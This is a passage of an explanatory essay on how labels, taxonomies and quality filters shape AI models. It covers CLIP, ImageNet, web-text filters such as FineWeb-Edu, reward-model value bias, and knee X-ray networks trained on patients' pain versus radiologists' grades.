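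Suppose a boy of twelve is waiting at a bus stop with his hood up, and someone photographs him. A model gives each category a score s for how well it fits the picture, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = e^s(c) / Σ e^s(c′)

The sum runs over every category on the list. With invented scores, the results for two lists are:

| Category | Score | List without "child" | List with "child" |
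|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.0 | 29% | 9% |
| Woman | 0.5 | 17% | 6% |
| Suspicious person | 1.5 | 47% | 15% |
| Animal | −0.5 | 6% | 2% |
| Child | 3.0 | – | 68% |

The model labels the boy a suspicious person when given the first list and a child when given the second, because the second list is longer and includes a better label for him. The photograph and the model's scores are the same in both cases. The model's bias also remains, since it still rates "suspicious person" 1.65 times as probable as "man".

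In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to classify 10,000 photographs of faces. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned from captioned pictures, and its users can choose any categories they like. The researchers' list had 14 combinations of race and gender, three categories related to crime and four non-human ones, such as "animal". CLIP put 29.5% of the faces aged 10 to 19 into the crime or non-human categories. When the researchers added "child" as a category, this fell to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, the share fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%.

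On the original list, CLIP put 14.4% of Black faces into non-human categories, against at most 7.6% for any other group. It had no fixed list of categories in training, so these associations must have come from elsewhere. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large public set of captioned web images, found that 60–70% of models' gender bias could be predicted from how often concepts and genders appear together in the data. Training on captions instead of a taxonomy therefore replaces the taxonomists' judgements with those of the people who write and post on the web.

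### Did trained models reproduce the categories?

The best defence of ImageNet is that most research used its 1,000-category subset, which has only three categories for people, all harmless. Models trained only on that subset were not trained on the slurs, and the audit did not change the subset.

The defence is weaker for models pretrained on the full collection. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 of these in a popular software library and found that most still used the old list. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models dated from after its release. However, developers usually replace a pretrained model's outputs when they adapt it to a new task, so it can no longer assign people to old categories such as "loser". Luccioni and Crawford did not test whether those categories still affected models after this change.

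Crawford and Paglen trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see their label. Many of the categories were offensive, and the model gave people offensive labels. Paglen calls the project "a provocation" in *ImageNet Roulette*. It shows what a model could learn from the dataset, but not what models in ordinary use had learned.

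Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on categories that people could easily picture and 53.0% on the rest. Random guessing would have scored under 1%. It reached 89% on "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures in that category showed old artefacts. The classifier had learned to recognise the images that search engines returned for the word, and its high accuracy made the category look more valid than it was.

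*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of labels. Researchers pretrained the same network on ImageNet's 1,000-category subset with and without labels, then fine-tuned both versions identically and tested them on 2,982 pictures of faces. The version pretrained with labels gave animal labels to between 1.8% and 6.0% of faces, depending on gender and skin tone, compared with at most 0.3% for the other version. Insulting person categories can't explain the gap, because the subset has none. Training on labels that are almost all for objects and animals may do little to teach a model to represent people well. But the two versions also learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the labels caused the gap.

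Models also seem to inherit ImageNet's ordinary mistakes. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet labels, and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on photographs with one correct label. Where the old and new labels agreed, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. Where the new label contradicted the old one, EVA-02 fell to 35.6% and GPT-5.4 to 46.1%. One would expect this reversal if EVA-02 had learned the dataset's conventions, including its errors. But the relabellers saw suggestions from other AI models and may have leaned towards answers that GPT-5.4 would also give, which could explain part of the reversal.

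### When the experts change their minds

Experts sometimes withdraw categories that had seemed to be facts. Crawford and Paglen recall that in 1972 librarians persuaded the Library of Congress to stop filing books on gay life under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its diagnostic manual.

A model trained on psychiatric records from before the vote would learn that a same-sex partner is evidence of a disorder. Checking its labels for consistency wouldn't help, because psychiatrists who followed the manual would have agreed with one another. Adding newer records would only weaken this association, because a model that can't distinguish old records from new ones would average the two rules, as it would with the two hospitals' cut-offs for a low temperature.

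Converting the old codes to new ones would be risky too. The association replaced the diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", which was for people distressed by their orientation. An automatic conversion would give that label to patients who had never complained of distress. Outdated species names can also mislead a model, but they don't label people as ill.

### Taxonomies in training data now

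Developers still sort training data into closed lists of categories, though language models now do much of the sorting. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, labels 23.6 billion web documents in twelve fields, including a subject scheme similar to the Dewey Decimal System used in libraries. Each document must have one main label in each field and may have a second, so the scheme is less restrictive than ImageNet's.

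*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examined what happens when raters have to pick one answer although several are defensible. That requirement can push them towards one answer more than another, and you can't tell from their choices alone that it has.

A list of categories can also inherit the limits of the models that apply it. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. It merges comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling models had trouble telling them apart. Anyone who uses the scheme to choose training text therefore cannot select one without the other.

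Safety taxonomies build on earlier ones, much as ImageNet built on WordNet. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) extends an earlier list compiled from AI companies' usage policies and older taxonomies. The training taxonomy of *Shieldstral* (2026), a content-moderation model, has 15 categories for hate, discrimination and harassment but only two for privacy. Its developers attribute the imbalance to the datasets they combined, not to a view that privacy matters less.

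Borrowing a taxonomy can also pass on its omissions. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), Egal and Taskin audited 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Most of those with clear definitions concern what a model produces or what a user intends. None covers a child who mentions that someone is hurting them. Egal and Taskin then sent six chatbots five invented messages from children. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. Yet all six recognised the abuse when a child described it happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret.

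This doesn't prove that the missing category caused the poor replies, since the study had no chatbot trained with such a category for comparison. Adding the category would also mean deciding what it covers. Children often say that their dad yelled at them, and a broad definition would flag thousands of ordinary complaints along with the real disclosures.

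## Filters that choose web text for quality

A developer who distrusts experts' headnotes and categories could train on raw text instead. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is spam, pornography, stray computer code or repeated privacy notices, so developers filter it before training. Filtering requires someone to choose a standard for good text.

### How a quality filter works

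The developer picks a set of good examples, such as Wikipedia articles, and trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page in the archive by how much it looks like a good example, and the developer keeps only the pages that score above a cut-off.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a page x:

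s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x))

Here g(x) is how common pages like x are among the good examples, and w(x) is how common they are on the web. Suppose the good examples are encyclopedia articles and news reports, and the archive has three pages about falls on staircases. With invented frequencies, the scores are:

| Page | Similar pages per 1,000 good examples | Similar pages per 1,000 web pages | Score |
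|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article on stair safety | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| News report about a tenant's fall | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Forum post on getting a landlord to mend a rail | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, only the encyclopedia article passes. The news report is the most typical of the good examples, but it scores lower because the web is full of similar reports. The forum post may be the only page that would help a tenant, but the formula doesn't measure usefulness or truth. If the developer had taken the good examples from advice forums, so that 12 in 1,000 resembled the post, it would have scored 12/16, or 0.75, and passed.

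Filtering improves models' scores on many tests. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on increasingly strict selections of web text, and accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But with most sets of good examples, the strictest selections made the models worse at predicting those examples. The filter helped mainly by removing bad pages, and the pages it kept did not closely resemble the examples.

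### The school newspaper study

OpenAI used a filter of this type for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Their examples of good text were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The rebuilt filter distinguished these from a random sample of Common Crawl 91.7% of the time.

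The team then scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers are all the same kind of writing but come from very different places, and the team could match each school's ZIP code or county with census data.

Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values added about one percentage point to a school's average score, and so did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. By the study's figures, a school in a wholly urban county, with homes worth four times as much and a share of graduates 40 points higher, would score about 11 points higher than a school in a wholly rural one. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

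An article's subject could make a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces written in the first or second person scored 5 points lower. The main comparison of schools didn't adjust for subject, so some of the gap between rich and poor areas may reflect what the students chose to write about.

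The filter's scores were only weakly related to other kinds of merit. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in score between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' marks barely predicted the filter's scores (a correlation of 0.12), but the essay question predicted them well. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which invited personal stories. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

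The team measured a filter but did not train a language model on the text that passed. GPT-3's developers, as Nait Saada and colleagues note, favoured high-scoring pages when sampling instead of applying a strict cut-off, so some low-scoring pages would have got through.

### Filters for educational value

Many developers now use a language model's judgments as their standard for good text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how this worked for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public dataset. Its developers asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They trained a small model to imitate the ratings, ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text and kept the pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original text.

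The developers told Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They chose the cut-off of 3 because it best balanced results on knowledge and reasoning tests with results on other tests. A model trained on the filtered pages scored 37% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on the unfiltered pages. Developers still use the dataset. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, reports training on FineWeb-Edu and on mathematics pages selected in a similar way.

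*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the filter used for DCLM, another popular dataset. The filter's examples of good text are machine-written responses to instructions and top-scoring answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, rather than encyclopedia articles. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a filter built the same way and found well-written, informative pages that the filter had given a 0% chance of being good. The filter may have learned to treat news articles, or anything that isn't a question and answer, as poor text.

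The type of classifier may contribute to such mistakes. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) adopted the same fast type as DCLM to save computing time. Its version works from words and phrases of up to three words, so its scores depend almost entirely on wording.

### What the newer filters favour

FineWeb-Edu's filter largely selects by subject. It keeps more pages on education and history and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. *Organize the Web*, which sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. A model trained on ordinary web text averaged 51.6% on nine tests, and one trained on text that had passed the FineWeb-Edu filter averaged 54.2%. The researchers then picked pages at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats as the filtered text. A model trained on those pages averaged 53.8%, which recovered 84% of the gain. For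 DCLM's filter, the same method recovered only 35% of the gain, so that filter depends more on which pages it picks within each topic.

What counts as quality also depends on the test. The best mixture for MMLU had far more science and technology. The best one for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, had more pages on hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. The FineWeb-Edu filter lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%.

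Style affects the ratings too. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average rating from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three filters, about 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed although the originals had failed.

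A clearer page may teach better, so some of those rating changes could be right. Llama also seems to rate pages too high. When master's students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had picked pages whose ratings changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

### Whose writing the filters remove

*Data Caricatures* (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 training datasets. An automatic classifier found it in about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth as often. These counts are rough because the classifier also picked up texts such as lists of rappers' names. Of the 16 filters the researchers tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English of white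 speakers. Two of the three exceptions included Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so favoring formal writing doesn't always put a dialect at a disadvantage.

*The FineWeb Datasets* gives some evidence that this affects trained models. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were generally worse than those trained on FineWeb at predicting African American tweets. They were also worse at predicting posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist content, though many developers would welcome that.

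Developers often use separate filters to remove hateful or sexual text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that these filters remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Quality filters can't simply replace them, since a filter based on Wikipedia does not necessarily remove harmful text.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four such filters on sentences that at least one had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. However, the team had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, and two students can't represent everyone the text might offend.

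### Political views

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of the training data behind three open models. More than 90% of the documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

Quality filters don't seem to be the main cause of the imbalance towards the left, because the least curated pretraining datasets leaned furthest left. The ratio of left to right was 2.55 in the Pile and 2.27 in RefinedWeb, compared with 1.77 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data and 1.66 in its more heavily filtered midtraining data. These datasets have different sources, so the figures don't prove that filtering reduces the imbalance. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples had a ratio of 6.28, although fewer than 3% of them took a side.

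On eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training data (0.88 on average). This is weaker evidence of inheritance than it sounds, because the stances in the pretraining datasets correlated even more strongly with one another (0.96). A model's stances would probably match another model's data almost as well.

### Values that survive preference training

A better way to test what models keep from pretraining is to give different models the same further training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the reward models used in preference training. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, called its base model.

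The team trained reward models from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 pairs of replies. They then asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared the scores using a list of words that experts had sorted into "agency", such as freedom and success, and "communion", such as love and family.

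The reward model based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the one based on Gemma did. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

More preference data reduced the difference between reward models based on Llama and those based on Gemma, but in runs with a second dataset, countering it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the base model.

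Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, before any training to follow instructions. Among ten reward models that other developers had released, the top ten answers of those based on Gemma included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For those based on Llama, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33, so both groups favored communion, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly.

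One-word answers are a narrow test of values, and the experiment doesn't show which texts or filters caused the difference. Gemma and Llama also differ in design, not only in data. But the preference data and settings were identical, so the difference must have come from the base models. A developer who collects ratings carefully can therefore end up with a model that has values none of the raters supplied.

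### Models trained on historical text

The influence of unlabelled text is easier to recognise when the text comes from another century. Some researchers train language models only on text from before a given date, to study the past or to test forecasts without exposing the model to later events. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and lists several other examples.

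The developers warn that *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, reproduces its sources' outlook, including views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy that are offensive today. A model can learn such views, and a period's style, without anyone labelling them as correct. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the time much better than a present-day model, though its text was less coherent.

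Publishers and libraries have also filtered historical text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of the tokens. Trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, preserve some ordinary speech but supplied only 0.07%. The model therefore learned mostly from people who could get a book published and whose books a university library kept.

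Turning such a model into a chatbot creates another difficulty, because annotators and modern language models would both bring in modern views. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the". Modern judgement still affected the smaller of their two training sets, because one language model ranked its answers and another, Claude Opus, wrote its questions.

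TypewriterLM assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, as it should, but this tests its knowledge and not the opinions it expresses. Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, would be better for testing opinions. Researchers could ask each model whether women should vote, for instance, and see whether the answer changes with the cut-off date.

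### Many authors, few selectors

Filtering puts a few people in charge of raw text, which otherwise mixes the values of a huge number of authors, few of whom have much influence alone. FineWeb-Edu's developers wrote one prompt, and how Llama applied it largely determined which 9% of 15 trillion tokens to keep. Expert curation also leaves decisions to fewer people. For example, twelve graduate students judged which of ImageNet's categories for people were offensive.

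Experts' rules are usually easier to inspect. Westlaw's guidelines tell editors what belongs in a headnote, and anyone can compare a headnote with the opinion it summarises. FineWeb-Edu's developers also published their prompt and cut-off, but a prompt to rate educational value doesn't show that almost no African American Language will remain. Researchers discovered this by measuring the filtered data. They can't do the same for GPT-4o or Llama 3 because, as *Data Caricatures* points out, the pretraining data for those models isn't available.

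Biased labels are easier to challenge than biased filtering. ImageNet's maintainers could reread their categories and withdraw the insulting ones because the labels were still attached to the photographs. Pages that fail a quality filter are left out of the dataset, so anyone checking the filter for bias has to look for the rejected pages in the unfiltered archive.

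## Knee X-rays graded by radiologists or by patients' pain

Patients can often supply a second label for a medical image, which makes it possible to check whether the expert's label left something out. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues did this for radiologists' grades of arthritic knees. They trained a neural network on patients' reports of pain and compared its scores with the radiologists' grades.

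### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

Osteoarthritis gradually damages a joint's cartilage and bone. Radiologists still judge its severity from X-rays using a scale that Kellgren and Lawrence published in 1957. Grades run from 0 to 4, and a grade of 2 or more usually counts as osteoarthritis. Each grade depends on three signs, which *Knee-xRAI* (2026) lists as narrowing of the space between the bones, bony spurs called osteophytes, and hardening of the bone under the cartilage. The grade doesn't take the patient's pain into account.

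Doctors also apply the scale inconsistently. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* gives reliability figures of 0.56 to 0.80 between raters across studies and 0.26 to 0.88 for raters regrading the same images. Averaging several radiologists' grades would remove much of the random error, but it couldn't capture causes of pain that the scale doesn't cover.

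The grade influences who gets a knee replacement. US guidance requires only some visible damage, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to have the operation. According to *Knee-xRAI*, a one-grade difference can change whether a patient gets steroid injections or a referral to a surgeon.

In recent hospital records, the X-ray grade seems to matter much more than pain in who gets a knee replacement. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,553 people with knee osteoarthritis in the records of Emory, a US health system. Among those with a recent pain score, the rate of knee replacement was twice as high when the grade was one standard deviation higher. It was only 5% higher when pain was one standard deviation worse, and that 5% difference could be due to chance.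 The analysis adjusted for three types of patient that the researchers had defined partly by pain, so it may understate pain's influence.

### More pain at the same grade

Pierson and colleagues used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants answered a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain).

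Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. They also had higher grades, with 56% of their knees at grade 2 or above compared with 46% overall. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. Patients with incomes under $50,000 and those without a college degree also reported more pain than others with the same grade.

The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress or physically harder lives, or from damage inside the knee that the scale misses. The first explanation points towards psychological and social support, the second towards physiotherapy, drugs or surgery. Earlier research had mostly favoured causes outside the knee, but it relied on radiologists' readings to measure the damage. For instance, Cutler, Meara and Stewart (2020), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain*, found few differences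 between clinicians' readings of X-rays from people with and without knee pain, which could mean either that X-rays contain little information about pain or that the readings leave that information out.

### Training a network on patients' pain

To find out which, the team trained a network to predict a knee's pain score from the X-ray alone. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. They then tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295 patients, whom they had set aside before starting their analysis.

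The network didn't escape expert judgement completely. It began as a network pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, and the quantity it learned to minimise had two parts:

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σⱼ (signⱼ − predicted signⱼ)²

The second part covers 19 readings by radiologists, including the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, and λ sets their weight. Predicting these readings guided the network towards medically meaningful features. But the network never received the readings as input, and the team selected versions of the network by how well they predicted pain.

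| Gap in average pain score | No adjustment | At the same grade | At the same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's scores for 43%, or 4.7 times as much. That ratio has a wide uncertainty range, 3.2 to 11.8, because it divides by a small number.

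### What "accounted for" means

The percentage is the share of the gap that disappears when researchers compare patients with the same score. For the network, the gap shrank by 4.5 of its 10.6 points, or about 43% when calculated before rounding.

In an invented example, group A has an average pain score of 40 and group B an average of 50, where higher scores mean more pain. Two measures each sort the same patients into "low" and "high" severity.

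| Measure | Group | Pain if low | Pain if high | Share rated high | Average pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | A | 36 | 46 | 40% | 40 |
| Grade | B | 45 | 55 | 50% | 50 |
| Network | A | 30 | 50 | 50% | 40 |
| Network | B | 36 | 56 | 70% | 50 |

Among patients with the same grade, group B reports 9 points more pain, so the grade accounts for 1 point of the 10-point gap, or 10%. Among patients with the same network rating, the difference is 6 points, so the network accounts for 40%. The network accounts for more because its ratings differ more between the groups (by 20 percentage points instead of 10) and because a high rating goes with a bigger increase in pain (20 points instead of 10). Multiplying these two numbers gives the points each measure accounts for, 0.2 × 20 = 4 for the network and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the grade.

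If the network could detect a patient's race from the X-ray, it could account for much of the racial gap in pain by predicting more pain for every Black patient, without finding any damage. Pierson and colleagues therefore checked whether the scores still predicted pain among people of the same race, income and education. They did, almost as strongly as before, and within every group they predicted pain better than the grade did. The team also trained the network at four of the study's five sites and tested it at the fifth. Averaged over the five possible arrangements, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Its advantage over the grade was smaller at these unfamiliar sites.

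Other expert scales did no better than the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. A score for joint narrowing accounted for 6% of the racial gap. For the 22% of observations with an MRI scan, radiologists' readings of the scan accounted for 2%, while the network accounted for 52% using the X-ray. The age of the Kellgren-Lawrence scale is therefore unlikely to be the only problem.

### Removing Black patients from the training data

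The team suspected that the network did well partly because it was trained on a diverse group of patients, so they retrained it without any Black patients. They also trained networks on five sets of the same size that kept the Black patients and left out randomly chosen others. These networks reduced the racial gap by 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average, compared with 2.3 times for the network trained without Black patients. Removing all the poorer or all the less educated patients had similar effects.

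The results therefore depend on which patients are in the training data as well as on who supplies the labels. But even a network trained without any X-rays from Black patients did more than twice as well as the radiologists. Pierson and colleagues point out that Kellgren and Lawrence developed their scale among white British patients, which may explain some of its omissions. The scale's origin can't explain all of them, because a network trained almost entirely on white Americans also picked up signal that the grade misses.

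### What a copy of the scale would miss

A network trained on patients' pain scores can learn to use any visible feature that goes with pain. Training it on radiologists' grades instead doesn't teach it to use features that cause pain but don't affect the grade.

To check their method, Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict radiologists' grades, and it captured 87% of the variation in them. Because its predictions were so close to the grades, they would probably leave most of the racial gap unexplained, as the grades do. But the study mainly compared the pain network with the radiologists, so it doesn't quite isolate the effect of changing the label source.

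Developers are still building models that copy radiologists' grades. *KneeFS-Net* (Alam, Mahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.863 with the grades in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figure fell to 0.656 on images from several other centres. *Knee-xRAI* measures the grading scale's three signs separately so that doctors can check its reasoning, and its developers confirmed that the model relies on them in line with the scale's logic. This makes the model easier to audit, but also likely to share the scale's omissions.

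Testing a model by its agreement with radiologists can also hide an improvement. Pierson and colleagues divided their network's scores into five levels, each with as many knees as the corresponding radiologist grade. The level matched the grade for only 49% of knees, so the network would look like a poor grader by the usual standard, although it predicted pain better than the grades did.

### Is the pain really in the knee?

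In Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), Jure Leskovec, a co-author of the study, concluded that "the pain is in the knee." He reasoned that if the pain came from elsewhere, even AI would fail to find it in an X-ray.

That claim goes further than the results support. More than half of the racial gap remained after adjusting for the network's score, and the score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Reported pain is itself a judgement, and two people with identical knees may answer the questionnaire differently because of stress, poor sleep, or what they think counts as severe.

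An X-ray can also contain clues to causes of pain outside the joint. Body weight, for example, affects both pain and how a knee looks on an X-ray. Pierson and colleagues adjusted for weight, age, smoking, past injuries and several other factors, and the score still predicted pain, though somewhat less strongly. But they couldn't adjust for everything, such as a lifetime of heavy work, which might leave traces in the bones and also cause pain in other ways.

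Salman, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction*, trained a network to predict which patients with one replaced knee would have the other replaced within five years. It scored 0.837 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and still scored 0.800 when the team blacked out the joint. The network predicted surgery rather than pain, but knee X-rays evidently contain useful information outside the joint.

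In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022) object that Pierson and colleagues gave no causal explanation of how the knee produces the extra pain. Nobody knows which features the network used, as Pierson's team acknowledged, so a surgeon can't tell whether it has found something an operation would fix.

The result supports the narrower conclusion that the X-rays contained information about pain that the expert scale left out, and that this information accounted for a substantial part of the racial gap. This holds whether the features cause the pain or only accompany it.

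### Who would benefit from surgery

Pierson and colleagues also estimated what would happen if doctors used the network's score to decide who could have surgery. They first counted a knee as eligible if the patient had severe pain and the knee had a grade of at least 3, and 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, keeping the total number of knees rated severe the same, 22% qualified.

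The team called this analysis speculative because they couldn't observe how surgeons decide. More fundamentally, a network trained on current pain doesn't predict how much an operation would reduce it. Suppose two patients both rate their pain 8 out of 10, so they have the same label. Surgery would bring one down to 2, because the joint causes the pain, and the other only to 7, because the nervous system has become oversensitive. The radiologists' grade has a similar weakness, since no trial had specifically shown that the benefit of knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks.

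Alkhatatbeh and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite treatment for a similar group. They sorted Emory's patients into three types, one of which had severe pain but only moderate grades. This group was 54% Black, compared with 29% for the group with the highest grades. Its patients were less likely to have a knee replaced within three years (18.3% against 27.8%). The researchers suggest that identifying such patients could prompt early pain management and referral for pain that originates in the nervous system, instead of repeated treatments aimed at the joint.

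Their description of this pain as out of proportion to the damage depends on the grade, which in the Emory data came from a deep learning model that assigns Kellgren-Lawrence grades. If Pierson and colleagues are right about what the scale misses, some of these patients have damage that the automated grades also miss. The scale's omission would then have passed from radiologists to the model and on to advice about treatment. A trial measuring how much such patients improve after surgery would be needed to decide between the two interpretations.

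Better grades alone probably wouldn't close the gap in surgery. White patients at Emory had knee replacements at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients with the same grade, reported pain, age, sex and patient type. Insurance, distance from a surgeon, patients' preferences and doctors' attitudes could all contribute, but the records didn't cover them. Grote and Keeling argue that the doctor's final decision is what matters morally, and that doctors can correct a biased score or misuse a fair one.

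### Health costs and surgery as labels

Using a measured outcome as the label doesn't guarantee a fairer model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers had trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost. Costs come from accounts, not doctors' opinions of severity, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

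At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, according to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary of the study. For example, if the system spent $1,000 per illness on White patients and $790 on Black patients, the average patient in either group would cost about $3,800, and a model that predicted costs perfectly would rate the two groups equally. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the model to predict chronic illnesses as well as costs reduced the bias by 84%.

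Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan were among the researchers on both studies, which found faults in opposite kinds of label. In each case the developer had chosen a label that stood in for what doctors wanted to know. The knee study's label was an expert's judgement, which missed something that patients' reports helped to recover. The cost study's label was a measured outcome that reflected an inequality, and using the number of chronic illnesses instead, a more clinical measure, largely removed that inequality.

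Surgery, a popular label in recent knee research, combines features of both. Salman and colleagues found that their network's predictions added much to an automated Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Among knees graded 3 or 4, 11.3% of the third with the lowest predicted risk had surgery within five years, compared with 52.7% of the third with the highest. This agrees with the earlier finding that the grade discards useful information. But the team warns that the model predicts who gets an operation, not whose joint deteriorates, and that access to surgery differs by race and sex. If hospitals used such a model to judge need, it could underestimate the needs of people who had trouble getting surgery, much as the cost model did.

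*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of research up to June 2026, found 33 studies of deep learning models that predict progression. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median accuracy, 0.87 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.79 for worsening symptoms and 0.78 for structural damage. The reviewers caution that the surgery figures partly reflect access to care. Only two of the studies predicted worsening symptoms alone, and 97% trained on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the dataset that Pierson and colleagues used. Researchers could repeat the 2021 experiment with Emory's records, which include X-rays and pain scores for about 20,000 people and the race of most of them. To compare a network trained on pain with an otherwise identical one trained on radiologists' grades, they would first need radiologists to grade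 the X-rays, because the existing grades come from a model.

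## Eleven intensive care doctors, eleven models

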